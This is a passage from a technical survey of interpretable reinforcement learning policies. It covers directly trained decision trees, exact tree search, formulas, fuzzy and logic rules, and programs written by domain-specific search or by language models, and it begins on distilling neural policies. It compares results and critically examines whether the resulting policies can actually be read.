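SYMPOL computes its gradients with the straight-through operator. Suppose a test checks whether the angular velocity is greater than 0.1, and the current value is 0.08. SYMPOL applies a smooth function to the difference of −0.02, which gives 0.495, and rounds this to 0, meaning "no". The agent acts on the rounded answer. When the training algorithm works backwards to improve the tree, it skips the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth function, about 0.25 here. If "no" led to a bad push, the threshold moves down a little towards 0.08.

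The choice of feature works in a similar way. Each test stores a score and a threshold for every feature but uses only the feature with the highest score. Training adjusts the scores, so a test on the angle can become a test on the angular velocity. These gradients are useful substitutes, since the true slope of a hard test is still zero, but following them is not guaranteed to raise the return.

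Marton and colleagues trained the trees with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from experience the current policy has just collected. It also uses a critic, a second model that estimates how much return to expect from each state. The critic in SYMPOL can be an ordinary neural network because it isn't used to choose actions after training, so it doesn't need to be interpretable.

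Hard trees are less stable to train than networks, since a single change near the root can send many states down a different path. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and averages its gradients over larger batches. It also keeps shrinking the feature scores towards zero, so that no feature's score grows too large for another feature to replace it. Removing any of these measures lowered the return.

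The table compares SYMPOL with hardened soft trees and with distilled trees, which are fitted to the actions of a trained network. It shows average returns over five training runs with five test episodes each. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part arm, and in Mountain Car, it rocks an underpowered car out of a valley.

| Task | SYMPOL | Hardened soft tree | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
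|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 128 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −205 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −221 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain Car | 94 | −10 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1343 | −1251 | −854 | −191 |

SYMPOL's advantage is largest on Pendulum and Lunar Lander, while the distilled trees do about as well on Acrobot and Mountain Car. SYMPOL's trees are also fairly small. They started with room for 255 nodes, counting both tests and leaves, but averaged 50.5 after Marton and colleagues removed redundant paths without changing any decision. The distilled trees averaged 60.3 nodes at depth 5 and 291.6 at depth 8. The hardened trees averaged only 16.5 but performed badly.

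The tuning favours SYMPOL in this comparison. The researchers tuned its settings for the return of the readable tree itself, but for the other two methods they tuned the soft tree or the network and then converted the best one. A soft tree with a slightly lower return might have lost much less of it when hardened, but the researchers would not have chosen it.

On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL still scored almost 300 points less than the network. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees with single-feature tests may not be ideal for tasks governed by physical relationships, and are better suited to categorical inputs, such as whether a square contains a wall. Their grid-world results support this. In the larger version of a task where the agent must find a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network and 0.799 for the better of the two distilled trees.

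Another grid world experiment showed why a readable policy is useful. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place, and SYMPOL solved the task reliably. But the tree showed that the agent had only learned to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. It hadn't learned to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did the unreadable policies. After they retrained SYMPOL with random positions, the new tree did test for the goal.

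A tree can also be trained with gradients without differentiating through its tests. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces DTPO, which uses the heuristics of ordinary regression trees to improve the policy step by step. This works because the training objective is a smooth function of the action probabilities in the leaves, even though those probabilities jump when a threshold moves. DTPO was competitive with VIPER, the standard distillation method, and on 4 of 17 tasks one of the tree methods beat the neural networks.

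### Paying to ask about a feature

Another approach changes the problem and leaves the learning algorithm mostly unchanged. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent make queries about the state before it acts, with a small penalty for each one. The policy receives a lower and an upper bound for each feature instead of the state itself, and the answers to the queries narrow these bounds.

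Suppose the pole's angle runs from 0 at the left limit to 1 at the right limit, so that 0.5 is vertical and a lean of 0.05 radians to the right is about 0.62. At first the agent knows only that the angle is between 0 and 1. It takes a reward penalty to ask whether the angle is above 0.5. The answer is yes, so the bounds become 0.5 and 1. It might then ask about the angular velocity before pushing the cart. After the cart and pole move, all the bounds return to 0 and 1, and the agent starts asking again.

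A deterministic policy that sees only the bounds is a decision tree. The starting bounds never change, so the first question is always the same, and each later question depends only on the answers so far. To write out the tree, a program gives the policy the starting bounds, records its question, and repeats this with the updated bounds for each possible answer until every path ends in a push. The policy may be a large neural network, but the extracted tree makes exactly the same decisions, so the network can be discarded with no hardening loss.

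Topin and colleagues' training procedure, CUSTARD, requires some changes to standard algorithms. Q-learning, for instance, estimates an action's value partly from the value of the next state. But the bounds reset after every push, so every push seems to lead to the same state, whether the pole is upright or about to fall. CUSTARD therefore trains a second Q-function that takes the true state as input and uses it to calculate the learning targets, while the policy still uses only the bounds.

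The penalty discourages unnecessary questions. In a production-planning task with seven items, the best possible return was −4, and VIPER reached it with trees of average depth 5.7 to 6.0. Three versions of CUSTARD, each using a different learning algorithm, came within 0.1 of that return with average depths of 3.9 to 4.3.

In another task, the agent drives 50 units along a road with three lanes. One lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward, and hitting a pothole in the other lanes reduces the reward by 5. The best version of CUSTARD averaged a reward of 49.2 with trees of average depth 9.7, while VIPER averaged 46.3. The version that used PPO averaged 45.4 with an average depth of only 1.0. An agent that never leaves the safe lane gets 45, so PPO had learned little more than to stay there.

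Kohler and colleagues later found this kind of failure on much simpler problems. They designed seven toy tasks in which the agent must sort 16 points into two classes. A balanced tree of depth 2 sorts every point correctly, and they checked that it was still the best solution when the penalty for asking questions was included. Neither the PPO version of CUSTARD nor a related algorithm with a firmer theoretical basis found this tree consistently. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise concludes that CUSTARD fails to learn trees for simple tasks.

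To find the cause, Kohler and colleagues started from an exact version of the algorithm, which used tables instead of neural networks and calculated gradients without sampling. This version found the best tree every time. When they replaced the policy table with a network, training soon got stuck at a lower return. When they replaced the Q-table instead, some runs succeeded but many didn't. The reformulated problem is therefore solvable in principle, and the networks' approximation errors cause the failures.

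PPO often produced a tree with no questions. A question helps only if the agent uses the answer well. On the pole task, asking which way the pole leans is useless until the agent has learned to push right after one answer and left after the other. Early in training, questions therefore seem only to lower the reward, and the agent may stop asking them before it learns to use the answers.

For classification, Kohler and colleagues found a solution that provably gets as close to the best tree as desired. Each new data point arrives at random, whatever the agent did before, so the chance that a point within given bounds belongs to a certain class doesn't depend on the policy. The bounds can therefore serve as the states of an ordinary Markov decision process. This doesn't carry over to pole balancing, where the angles that occur within given bounds depend on how the agent has been pushing. They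 left sequential problems like this one as an open question.

Even the exact method requires a lot of computation as the number of possible thresholds per question grows. With d features, p possible thresholds per question and at most M questions in a row, there can be up to (2pd)^M different sets of bounds. For the pole task, which has four features and three questions, the maximum is 512 with one threshold and 373,248 with nine.

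Direct training is still less common than indirect training. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) note in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* that most research on trees for sequential decisions focuses on imitating neural networks.

### Searching for the best tree exactly

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a decision tree policy can be computed without learning from experience. Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT, expresses the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear programme and solves it with a general-purpose solver. Such a programme is an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers.

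The programme starts from a standard way of solving Markov decision processes. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. Write p₀(s) for the probability of starting in s. The solver maximises the total of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, subject to one equation for every state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

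The left side counts departures from state s, and the right side counts arrivals, either at the start of an episode or from another state. These equations handle the problem of changing data because the visit counts have to change with the tree, so the solver always evaluates a tree on the states that tree would reach.

Further constraints force the policy to be a tree of a given depth. Each test must use one feature and one threshold, each leaf must choose one action, and every state has to follow the tests to a leaf. The visit count x(s, a) must be zero unless the leaf for state s chooses action a. In the programme this reads

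x(s, a) ≤ π(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where π(s, a) is 1 if the tree takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99 the limit is either 0 or 100. All the discounted visits together add up to 100, so the limit never restricts an action that the tree does choose.

The solver keeps the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of that depth. When the best tree's return equals the bound, the solver has proved that no better tree of that depth exists.

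The size of the programme grows with the number of states, and the solving time can grow exponentially. The four-by-four Frozen Lake has 16 states and needs 328 variables. A simplified blackjack with 533 states needs 6,187, and the solver took about seven minutes to prove its depth-3 tree optimal. The stock-keeping problem took 42 minutes. Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent has 2,424 states and needs 61,239 variables. After two hours the solver's tree scored only 0.43, where 1 is the score of the best unrestricted policy. In about 20 seconds, VIPER found a depth-3 tree that scored 0.80.

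The pole task isn't suitable for OMDT as it stands because its four state variables are continuous. Dividing each into 20 intervals would give 160,000 states, 66 times as many as tic-tac-toe has, and somebody would still have to work out the transition probabilities.

Xiong and colleagues designed SPOT to handle larger problems by alternating between two steps instead of solving one huge programme. It calculates the value of every state under the current tree, then searches for the tree whose actions score best according to those values. Because the values stay fixed during the search, the score of an action in one state doesn't depend on what the tree does in other states.

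SPOT splits the possible trees into groups and discards a group once it can show that no tree in it beats the best one found so far. It quickly computes an upper bound for each group by choosing the best tree in the group for each state separately, ignoring the requirement that all states share one tree. On a model of a network protocol with 4,093 states, SPOT solved one subproblem in 16 seconds on ten processor cores, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 11,528 seconds. On a model with 7,958 states, SPOT took 43 seconds and Gurobi hadn't finished after four hours. Neither finished within four hours on tic-tac-toe or on a game where a tiger chases an antelope.

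The gains in return are less clear. With an hour per problem and trees of depth 3, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine problems and lost on four. At depth 4 it won on seven. Starting SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes sometimes helped, raising the score on the 4,093-state model at depth 3 from about −0.01 to 0.64, but in the tiger game it lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.65. Some of the large percentage gains that Xiong and colleagues report are small in absolute terms, such as a 506% gain that is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029.

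SPOT also lacks OMDT's main guarantee. It can prove that a tree is the best one for the current state values, but those values come from the previous tree. Xiong and colleagues prove that the whole procedure reaches the optimum if the trees can represent an optimal unrestricted policy, but they offer no such proof for small trees that can't. They also took shortcuts in their experiments, such as stopping each search after five minutes and letting each part of the tree change only half the time.

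### Measuring the approximation error

Once a solver has proved a tree optimal, the optimisation error is zero, so any remaining gap to the unrestricted optimum is approximation error. OMDT proved depth-3 trees optimal on seven problems. On five of them, the tree matched the unrestricted optimum to two decimal places. The other two were versions of Frozen Lake, where the approximation error was at most 0.05. Limiting the policy to eight leaves therefore reduced the return very little on these problems, but they may be unusually favourable cases because the solver could finish them within two hours.

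An unfinished run is still informative because the solver reports an upper bound along with the best tree it has found. Suppose it stops with a tree that scores 0.70 and an upper bound of 0.90. The best possible tree of that depth then scores between 0.70 and 0.90, so the approximation error is between 0.10 and 0.30, and the optimisation error is at most 0.20.

Results from other methods, or from the same method at other depths, can narrow the range. VIPER's depth-3 tree for tic-tac-toe scored 0.80, so the approximation error there is at most 0.20, and at least 0.37 of OMDT's loss was optimisation error. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues on a 6,825-state model of a wireless network, OMDT scored 0.99 at depth 3 but only 0.38 at depth 4. Every depth-3 tree can be written as a depth-4 tree by adding tests that make no difference, so the best depth-4 tree must score at least 0.99, and the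 drop was entirely due to the search.

Nobody has comparable bounds for Lunar Lander, where the state is continuous. SYMPOL's tree scored −57 and the network scored 241, but part of that gap may come from the training rather than the limits of a 255-node tree.

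## How can formulas, rules and programs be found that act as policies?

A formula can represent the slanted boundary of the linear pole policy exactly, which a small decision tree can't. Formulas, fuzzy rules, logic rules and programs are the other policy types in the direct family. As with trees, gradients can't adjust their structure directly, so most research is on how to search over structures.

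### Formulas

A formula can compute the action itself, such as the force on the cart, or it can score every available action so that the agent takes the one with the highest score. In 2012, Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues, in *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas*, chose scoring. On the pole task, let u be +1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left. One scoring formula is

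u × (angle + angular velocity)

When the pole leans right by 0.05 radians and swings back at 0.2 radians per second, the formula gives −0.15 for a push to the right and +0.15 for a push to the left, so the agent pushes left. The formula has five symbols. Restoring the factor of 0.5 on the angular velocity would bring it to seven, and Maes and colleagues allowed at most six.

Such a tight limit makes sense given the number of candidate formulas. Suppose a formula may use the four state variables, the push u, and the operators +, − and ×. A formula with n operators has n + 1 places for quantities, so there are 3ⁿ × 5ⁿ⁺¹ ways to fill it in, times the number of ways to place the brackets.

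| Symbols | Operators | Ways to place brackets | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 75 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2,250 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 84,375 |
| 9 | 4 | 14 | 3,543,750 |
| 11 | 5 | 42 | 159,468,750 |

Many of these formulas define the same policy. Swapping the two sides of a sum doesn't change the policy, and neither does adding the cart's position to a score, since that changes the scores of both pushes by the same amount. Maes and colleagues therefore represent each policy by its shortest formula.

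One method treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of pulls among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate policy is one arm, and a pull can be one episode. Suppose one formula has averaged 200 steps over 50 episodes and another has averaged 180 over two. The second average is far less certain, so a typical bandit algorithm would try that formula again before giving up on it. But every formula needs at least one trial, which rules out this method for long formulas because there are too many of them.

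Daniel Hein and colleagues search for larger formulas with genetic programming. They start with a population of random formulas, keep those with the highest returns, and produce new ones by changing part of one formula or swapping parts between two. They designed the method for industrial plants, where nobody wants to try out thousands of random controllers, so it fits a model of the plant to recordings of normal operation and runs all the trials in that model. If the model is wrong somewhere, the search may favour formulas that score well only because of the error.

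Mikel Landajuela and colleagues (2021) instead trained a neural network to propose formulas. The network writes a formula one symbol at a time, and the agent tries it out. Training then makes the choices behind only the best-scoring formulas more likely, because the researchers need one excellent formula rather than a good average. They discard the network at the end. For robots with several joints, they start from a trained neural policy, as in the indirect route, and replace its outputs with formulas one at a time.

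### Fuzzy controllers

In a fuzzy controller, several if-then rules can apply at once, each to some degree. Suppose the agent can choose how hard to push the cart. One rule might be

If the pole leans right, push right with 10 newtons.

The degree to which "the pole leans right" is true is called its membership. In this example, it rises steadily from 0 at an angle of −0.1 radians to 1 at +0.1. At 0.05 radians it is 0.75, and the membership of "leans left" is the remaining 0.25. The controller's other three rules are to push left with 10 newtons if the pole leans left, push right with 10 if it swings right, and push left with 10 if it swings left. Between −0.2 and +0.2 radians per second, the membership of "swings right" rises from 0 to 1 and that of "swings left" falls from 1 to 0.

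In the example state, the pole swings left at 0.2 radians per second, so "swings left" is fully true and "swings right" is false. The controller takes the average of the four pushes, weighted by membership:

(0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 + 0 × 10 − 1 × 10) / 2 = −2.5

It pushes left with 2.5 newtons. Within these ranges, the four rules always give a force of 50 × (angle + 0.5 × angular velocity), so they are the linear pole policy written in words.

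Each rule makes sense alone, but the push is an average over several rules, which a reader has to work out. This becomes hard with dozens of overlapping rules, which fits the description of fuzzy controllers as "decomposable" in the survey by Glanois and colleagues.

The search has to find the memberships and the pushes, and possibly which variables each rule uses. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites two methods by Hein and colleagues. One uses particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate settings move through the space of possible values, each drawn towards the best found so far. The other adds genetic programming, which can also change the structure of the rules.

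### Logic rules

All the policies so far take a fixed list of numbers as input. That is awkward for a robot that stacks blocks, because the list grows with every extra block. Glanois and colleagues point out that descriptions of this kind fix the number of objects and can't generalise over objects and relations. A logic rule can, because it contains variables:

Move X to the floor if X has nothing on top of it and X is on another block.

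Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning, which Zhengyao Jiang and Shan Luo published in 2019, learns such rules with gradients. The designer supplies the basic relations, such as "X is on Y", and templates that set the form of the rules, for instance two conditions and at most three variables. A program then lists every rule that fits a template, and each rule gets an adjustable weight.

Suppose there are only three candidate rules for moving X to the floor. Candidate 1 is the rule above, candidate 2 requires only that X is on another block, and candidate 3 requires only that nothing is on X. Their weights are 2, 0 and 0. The softmax function turns these weights into positive shares that add up to 1, here 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 after rounding. In a tower with block a on b and b on c, all three candidates allow moving a, so moving a scores 1. Only candidate 2 allows moving b, which scores 0.11, and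 none allows moving c. Dividing each score by the total gives a 90% chance of moving a and a 10% chance of moving b. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so a policy gradient method can raise the weights of candidates that lead to high returns.

Some rules depend on the conclusions of others. For example, X is above Z if X is on Z, or if X is on some Y that is above Z. The method handles this by forward chaining, which applies all the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats. In the three-block tower, the first round derives that a is above b and b is above c, and the second derives that a is above c.

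Adding a block adds facts but no weights, so the rules can be used on larger problems without retraining. Jiang and Luo trained on four blocks, and the rules still worked with seven. But the number of chaining rounds is fixed in advance, and a tall enough tower needs more.

The amount of computation grows in two ways. With three relations between pairs of objects and three variables, there are 27 possible conditions and 351 ways to choose two of them. A fourth variable raises the 351 to 1,128. In each round, the program also has to check every candidate rule for every assignment of objects to variables. With three variables, there are 125 assignments for five objects and 8,000 for twenty. NUDGE, a later method, uses a trained network to shorten the list of candidates.

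The learned policy also starts as a weighted mixture of candidate rules, and it reads as a short list of rules only if training concentrates the weight on a few of them. If the method creates a new relation as an intermediate step, a person has to work out what that relation means.

### Programs in a purpose-built language

A decision tree is a program written in a small language that has only "if", "else" and actions. A domain-specific language extends this idea. Its designer writes a grammar that specifies which quantities a program may inspect, which operations it may use and which actions it may take, and the search considers only programs that the grammar allows. A good language keeps the search small and the programs readable, but designing one requires enough knowledge of the task.

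In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) designed such a language for job shop scheduling. Each job must pass through several machines in a given order, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules for this, such as "take the operation with the shortest processing time first". A program in the language is either one of five such rules or an if-else statement whose branches are themselves programs. Each condition tests whether a weighted sum of five quantities is positive. These include the share of machines that are free and how evenly work is spread across machines.

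One program that their system, ProRL, discovered has two conditions:

1. If 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, choose the job with the most work remaining.
2. Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining.
3. Otherwise, choose the shortest processing time.

Here AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations available, and LD, JD and ST measure the balance of machine load, remaining job time and shortest remaining operations. Suppose LD = 0.2, AM = 0.5, AO = 0.4, JD = 0.3 and ST = 0.6. The first sum is −0.14 and the second is 0.49, so the program picks the job with the fewest operations remaining. The program is an oblique tree, which is a decision tree that tests weighted sums instead of single features, and each leaf is a familiar dispatching rule.

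ProRL searches in two nested loops. The outer loop randomly changes the best program so far, for instance by replacing a branch. For each new program, the inner loop keeps the structure fixed and tunes the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from earlier results which weights are worth trying next. Both loops need only the length of the finished schedule, so ProRL requires neither gradients nor a neural teacher.

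Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on what the depth limit costs. If d is the depth of the program, V\* the best achievable value of a state and V the value under the best program of that depth, then

V\* − V ≤ (L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) × cᵈ

L_V and L_Q measure how sharply the optimal values can change between similar states. Every test is assumed to shrink the set of states it splits by a factor c, which is below 1, so the loss falls exponentially with depth.

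In practice the bound is weak. The proof relies on each test shrinking the diameter of a region, the distance between its two most different states, but halving a region along one of five quantities barely does this. After four such cuts along different quantities, the diameter is still 63% of the original. With γ = 0.99, the bound then exceeds the difference in value between the best and worst states. The bound also covers only approximation error, not the error that arises if the search misses the best program. It compares programs only with policies that take the same five quantities as input and choose among the same five rules, so it doesn't cover schedules that no mixture of these rules can produce. In their experiments, the researchers simply capped the depth at 4 because large programs are hard for people to understand.

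They measured how much longer each schedule took than the best known one. The table gives average gaps for five of their sixteen sets of standard problems. PPO is the policy gradient algorithm that also trained SYMPOL's trees, and here it trained a neural network to choose among the same dispatching rules. CP-SAT is a conventional solver that was given an hour per problem.

| Problem set (jobs × machines) | Best single rule | Network trained with PPO | ProRL | CP-SAT |
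|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA, 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| TA, 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| TA, 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| TA, 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| DMU, 30 × 20 | 26.4% | 22.5% | 16.2% | 4.4% |

ProRL beat the network on all sixteen sets, and training took about 22 minutes per problem instead of more than an hour. With 100 episodes, or about 50 seconds, it already beat the network. The solver did better than ProRL on all but the largest problems. Some neural methods that build whole schedules also did better on the smaller sets. On the 15 × 15 problems, the best of them had a gap of 6.5%.

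Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem and scored it on that same problem. Their results show that the language contains good programs and that ProRL can find them, but not that a program found for this week's orders would also work for next week's.

### Programs written by language models

A large language model can write a policy in an ordinary programming language such as Python, so nobody has to design a special language. It has been trained on a great deal of human code, including controllers, and rarely proposes nonsense. Usually, the model writes a policy, the researchers' software runs it, the model uses the results to write an improved version, and the cycle repeats.

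In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o in this way on Lunar Lander. They kept a population of ten programs and asked the model to modify or combine the better ones. With about 45 calls to the model, two methods that gave it little feedback beyond scores averaged returns of 9.1 and 6.2. A third method, EvoEngineer, averaged 66.6. It also gave the model statistics on the episodes, descriptions of typical failures and hints about the task. These were all added together, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the hints.

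Extending the third method to about 200 calls produced a 59-line program with an average return of 143.6. A network trained with PPO for a similar number of steps averaged 214. However, the program succeeded more often, reaching a return of at least 200 in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for the network. Guo and colleagues emphasise this difference, but if the final test used ten episodes, as evaluations during the search did, the program succeeded only once more than the network. They also don't report how much results varied between runs for the longer search.

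Language models are better at choosing the structure of a controller than its exact numbers. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) therefore tune the numbers separately. Their software replaces every number in a program with an adjustable parameter, then makes random changes to the parameters over 100 rounds, keeping those that raise the return. The language model receives the best of the tuned programs and proposes new structures. They used a small open model with 7 billion parameters and compared two versions of the search, giving each the same amount of time.

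| Task | Return without tuning | Return with tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62 | 181 |
| Simulated Unitree A1 robot | 34 | 153 |

Tuning helped most on the two four-legged robots, which have the most joints to control.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tunes numbers only where the task requires it. For Atari games, the model writes the whole program, including the numbers, and revises it after each episode. In Pong, an early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and held it still when it was within 8 pixels of that height. It lost with a score of −8. Because the paddle kept arriving late, the model changed the target to the ball's height five time steps ahead and reduced the tolerance to 4 pixels. The revised program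 scored +18 in the next episode, out of a maximum of 21.

Suppose the ball is 100 pixels from the top and falling by 3 pixels per step, and the paddle is at 108. The old program keeps the paddle still because it is within 8 pixels of the ball. The new program predicts that the ball will be at 115 and moves the paddle down.

The programs scored higher than PPO on all six Atari games when PPO had 100,000 steps of experience, and on three of the six when it had 20 million. Each run needed 20 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. However, the comparison uses the best single episode of each run, which favours a program that is sometimes lucky. Revision was also erratic, with 72% of episodes scoring below the best earlier one in the same run, so it was important to keep the best program.

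For simulated robots, the model writes 14 features, such as the robot's forward speed or the combined angle of its back legs, and a random search finds the weights that turn them into joint torques. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the resulting policy covered 213 metres in 1,000 steps and had a return of 3,959. Two methods that planned with a simulator written by the model had negative returns. High returns didn't always mean good walking. The humanoid robot had a return of 473 but finished slightly behind its starting point, because the task gives a reward at each step for staying upright.

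Separating structure from numbers also makes a program easier to repair. Ahmed and colleagues wrote three controllers for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, and then changed the physics in eight ways. All three controllers worked without modification under four of the changes, including stronger gravity. Refitting the numbers repaired three of five failures. It failed under reversed gravity because flapping now had the opposite effect and the program needed different logic.

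The largest of these studies is *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra the environment's source code, which contains the exact rules for transitions and rewards. The agent read the code, wrote a policy, tested it and revised it without human help. While acting, the finished policy had access only to the information an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would have. The researchers also ran a version in which the coding agent had no access to the source code.

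The next table shows some of their results. In the StarCraft battles, each unit follows its own copy of the policy. DoorKey is a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door. The baselines are QMIX for StarCraft, DQN for DoorKey, and PPO for the others, all standard algorithms that learn without a model of the environment.

| Task | Learned network | Program, no source code | Program, with source code |
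|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 against 9 marines (% won) | 95 | 79 | 85 |
| StarCraft, corridor (% won) | 0 | 94 | 99 |
| DoorKey (% solved) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander, no wind (return) | 228 | 291 | 290 |
| Bipedal Walker (return) | 209 | 236 | 296 |
| Bipedal Walker, hardcore (return) | −96 | −28 | −13 |

With the source code, the programs beat these baselines on 15 of 16 tasks, though some of the baselines were weak. DreamerV3, which learns its own model of the environment, solved DoorKey and did better than the programs on both Bipedal Walker tasks. But the programs needed far less experience on DoorKey, where they reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 steps on average, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3. The difference was much smaller on Bipedal Walker, where the programs needed about 530,000 steps and PPO needed 633,000.

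Most of the programs' advantage over the baselines didn't depend on reading the source code, despite the paper's title. Reading it raised the average score on eight tasks, made no difference on five and lowered it slightly on three. A comparison with Guo and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the source code wasn't essential. Their programs for Lunar Lander fell well short of PPO in January 2026, while the programs in this paper beat it by about 60 points in November, even without source code. The much stronger language model is a likely explanation, although the two studies also used different versions of the task and different feedback.

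Paying for the language model replaces much of the cost of training. Zhang and colleagues estimate an average of $0.91 per task for the grid worlds, about $14 for Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, $17 for StarCraft and $26 for a set of coordination tasks. Guo and colleagues note that paying for a language model to save steps may not be worthwhile in simulation, where steps cost almost nothing. It becomes worthwhile when every episode wears down a real robot.

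Programs did worst on tasks that required fine continuous control and where the agent could learn only from recorded data. On nine walking and running datasets, they averaged a normalised score of 60, compared with 81 for the best learning method in the comparison.

### Are the programs readable, and has anyone checked?

None of these studies tested whether people could read the programs. Guo and colleagues counted lines and branches, Hu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain one of ProRL's programs, and the others inspected examples themselves. The claim that code is readable therefore rests largely on its length and on the judgement of the people who produced it.

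The programs vary widely in length. The Pong program has two numbers and a few comparisons, and anyone who has played the game can follow it. Bosio and colleagues report fewer than 35 lines for each of their programs. One of the StarCraft programs has more than 170 lines and carries 15 variables over from one step to the next, so a reader who knows only the current situation can't work out the next action. It also contains branches for other maps that never run on the map it is used on.

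For the walking tasks with recorded data, some of the "programs" look up similar situations in a stored sample and combine the actions recorded there. One policy for a hopping robot stores 48,000 such examples. The lookup code may be short, but the policy is mostly data, and nobody can read it as a rule. The HalfCheetah controller in *Code to Control* has a milder form of this problem. Its 14 features are clearly described, but the torques depend on 84 weights that the printed code doesn't include.

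Short programs can also be misleading, because some of their tests may have no effect. Bosio and colleagues' program for the four-legged robot checks whether a measure of uprightness is below 1.131 and, if not, whether its absolute value is below 0.825. Any number that passes the second test also passes the first, so the second branch can never run. The program for the ball and cup acts only if a distance is greater than −12.071, which is always true. The numerical search may have pushed these thresholds to values where the tests no longer matter. In the Flappy Bird program, three tests have no effect because both outcomes of each are to do nothing.

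A careful reader can find and delete such tests, which is an advantage programs have over neural networks. Wrong names are more dangerous. The cheetah program begins with a comment that the first 8 of its 17 inputs are positions and the other 9 are velocities, but it then labels inputs 4 to 6 "vel" and multiplies the first of them by −12.241 to control a joint. A reader who trusts the label will wrongly conclude that the joint responds to a velocity rather than a position. The language model wrote the names and comments, and the search doesn't correct wrong names because they don't lower the return.

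A user study could detect this by asking people what the robot cheetah would do if it sped up, which they would probably get wrong. Asking them to calculate its next action from the 17 numbers would not detect it, because they can do that correctly whatever the variables are called.

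## Can a trained neural policy be converted into a readable one?

The indirect route first trains a neural policy, the teacher, and then fits a readable policy, the student, to replace it. The second step looks like ordinary supervised learning, because the teacher can supply the labels that tree-fitting algorithms such as CART need.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) gave a reason to expect this conversion to work. They pointed to findings from supervised learning that large networks outperform small models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If the same is true of policies, a good small decision tree often exists but is hard to find, and training a tree to copy the neural policy is a way to reduce the optimisation error.

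### Why plain copying fails

The simplest way to copy a teacher is behaviour cloning, which records the states the teacher visits and the actions it takes, then fits the student to these records. On the pole task, a good teacher keeps the pole almost vertical, so the records contain thousands of states with a lean of less than a degree and almost none with a lean of eight degrees. A tree fitted to them still chooses a push at eight degrees, but with almost no data to support the choice. Sooner or later the student makes a mistake, the pole leans further than it ever did under the teacher, and more mistakes follow.

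*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the student can perform than the teacher. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, and the penalty at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the student's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by at most T²ε. With T = 500 and ε = 0.001, the student makes about half a mistake per episode on average in the teacher's states, but one mistake can incur penalties on up to 500 steps, so the bound is 250. If the first mistake always drops the pole, the average episode lasts about 393 steps instead of 500, even though the student matches 99.9% of the records.

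Recording more of the teacher's episodes doesn't solve this. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human player as the teacher. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the records had no examples of what to do right next to one.

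### Labelling the student's own states

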